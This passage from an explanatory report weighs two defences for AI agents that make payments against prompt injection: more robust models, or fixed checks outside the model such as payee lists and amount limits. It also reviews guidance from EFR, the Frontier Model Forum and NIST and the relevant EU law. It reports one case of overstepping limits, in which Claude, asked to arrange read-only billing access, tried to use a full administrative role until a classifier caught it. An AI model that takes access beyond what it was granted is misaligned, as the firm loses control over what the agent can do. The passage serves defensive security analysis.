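As Yin points out, a recorded confirmation shows that somebody authorised an action, but not whether the action was correct. If the owner approves the fraudster's account number without phoning the cleaning company, the firm still loses €480, even though it has a better record of the payment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through can create an "illusion of oversight".

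### Better models or a check outside them

The disagreement is about whether a firm should rely mainly on the model's resistance or on other defences. Hardly anyone argues that a firm should rely on the model alone, or that the model's resistance is irrelevant.

Those who expect better models to make agents secure can point to rapid progress. An attack success rate of 0.09% with no other safeguard would have seemed remote when AgentDojo appeared in 2024. Models can also judge context in ways that fixed rules can't. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude was asked to arrange read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch. A rule could have blocked that role, but nobody can write a rule for every such case. Strict designs also make agents less useful, and the results for CaMeL, one such design, suggest that many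 users would switch it off.

The opposing view is that security needs guarantees. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. A rate of 0.09% is much better, but a persistent attacker can still get through, as the earlier calculations showed. A firm also cannot control when its supplier changes the model. On this view, at least one check has to produce the same result whatever the model does.

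Anthropic's position combines parts of both. By making auto mode the default, it replaced most human approvals with a classifier, which can be wrong, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems. In its response to NIST, Anthropic wrote that no model will ever be perfectly robust, and that designs which depend on perfect behaviour "will eventually fail". It pointed out that an agent that makes payments may not need to be able to pay every possible recipient. It also warned against rules that would lock in particular designs too early.

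In a March response, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called prompt injection "currently unsolved" and recommended combining fixed controls with defences that use a model's reasoning. In its June brief, the Forum added that security should not rely on detection alone, but that fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well.

How much a fixed check can achieve depends on whether the owner's wishes can be written as a rule. This is fairly easy for payments, because the amount and the account number are separate fields that software can compare. At least one check outside the model is therefore most justified when an agent handles money. Dealing with a blocked first payment to a new supplier takes the owner a minute, whereas an agent with an unlimited payment tool could lose the firm's whole balance. It is much harder to write a rule for whether an email to a supplier reveals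 too much, or whether a hotel suits the traveller, so improvements there will have to come mostly from better models.

### What financial bodies recommend and what the law requires

Security specialists from leading European banks and insurers favour checks outside the model. Their report, *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance*, published by the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR) in June 2026, recommends that fixed rules check amounts and recipients before a tool runs, and that firms "do not rely on LLM reasoning alone". In its example, a customer service agent has a refund tool. The software blocks any refund that changes the recipient's account number or exceeds an approved amount, and records every attempt.

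EFR also recommends separate credentials for each agent, a person's approval for sensitive or irreversible actions, and automatic shut-offs when tools fail. Another proposal is to give each payment order a unique key so that the payment system can recognise a repeat. This would prevent a double payment if the invoice agent resent the same order after a lost connection, but it would not prevent the second payment to the stationer, because the owner's card payment would have no matching key.

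Some of the advice goes further than the evidence supports. EFR recommends that firms strip embedded instructions from everything an agent reads, which no filter can do reliably. The paper presents no tests of its proposals, so it is best read as informed professional opinion. But its advice on payment limits and recipient lists agrees well with the experiments.

None of this guidance is compulsory. EFR says that its paper is not mandatory, even for the firms that contributed to it, and that it is seeking members' views before promoting the recommendations. FINOS's framework for financial firms, which EFR lists among its sources, is also voluntary, as is NIST's guidance in the United States.

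The binding rules are mostly general. EU law on strong authentication and on checking a recipient's name applies to a payment whether a person or an agent prepared it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems and technology suppliers, which would include any agents they use. A supervisor could well regard a payment agent without limits as poor risk management. But the Act does not specifically require a payee list or any other fixed check on an agent's tool calls, and it does not apply to an ordinary small firm that uses an agent to pay its bills.

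EFR also suggests that insurers' agents would violate Article 55 of the EU's AI Act if a faulty model led them to withdraw cover across the industry. This seems doubtful because Article 55 sets duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, not for firms that use them.
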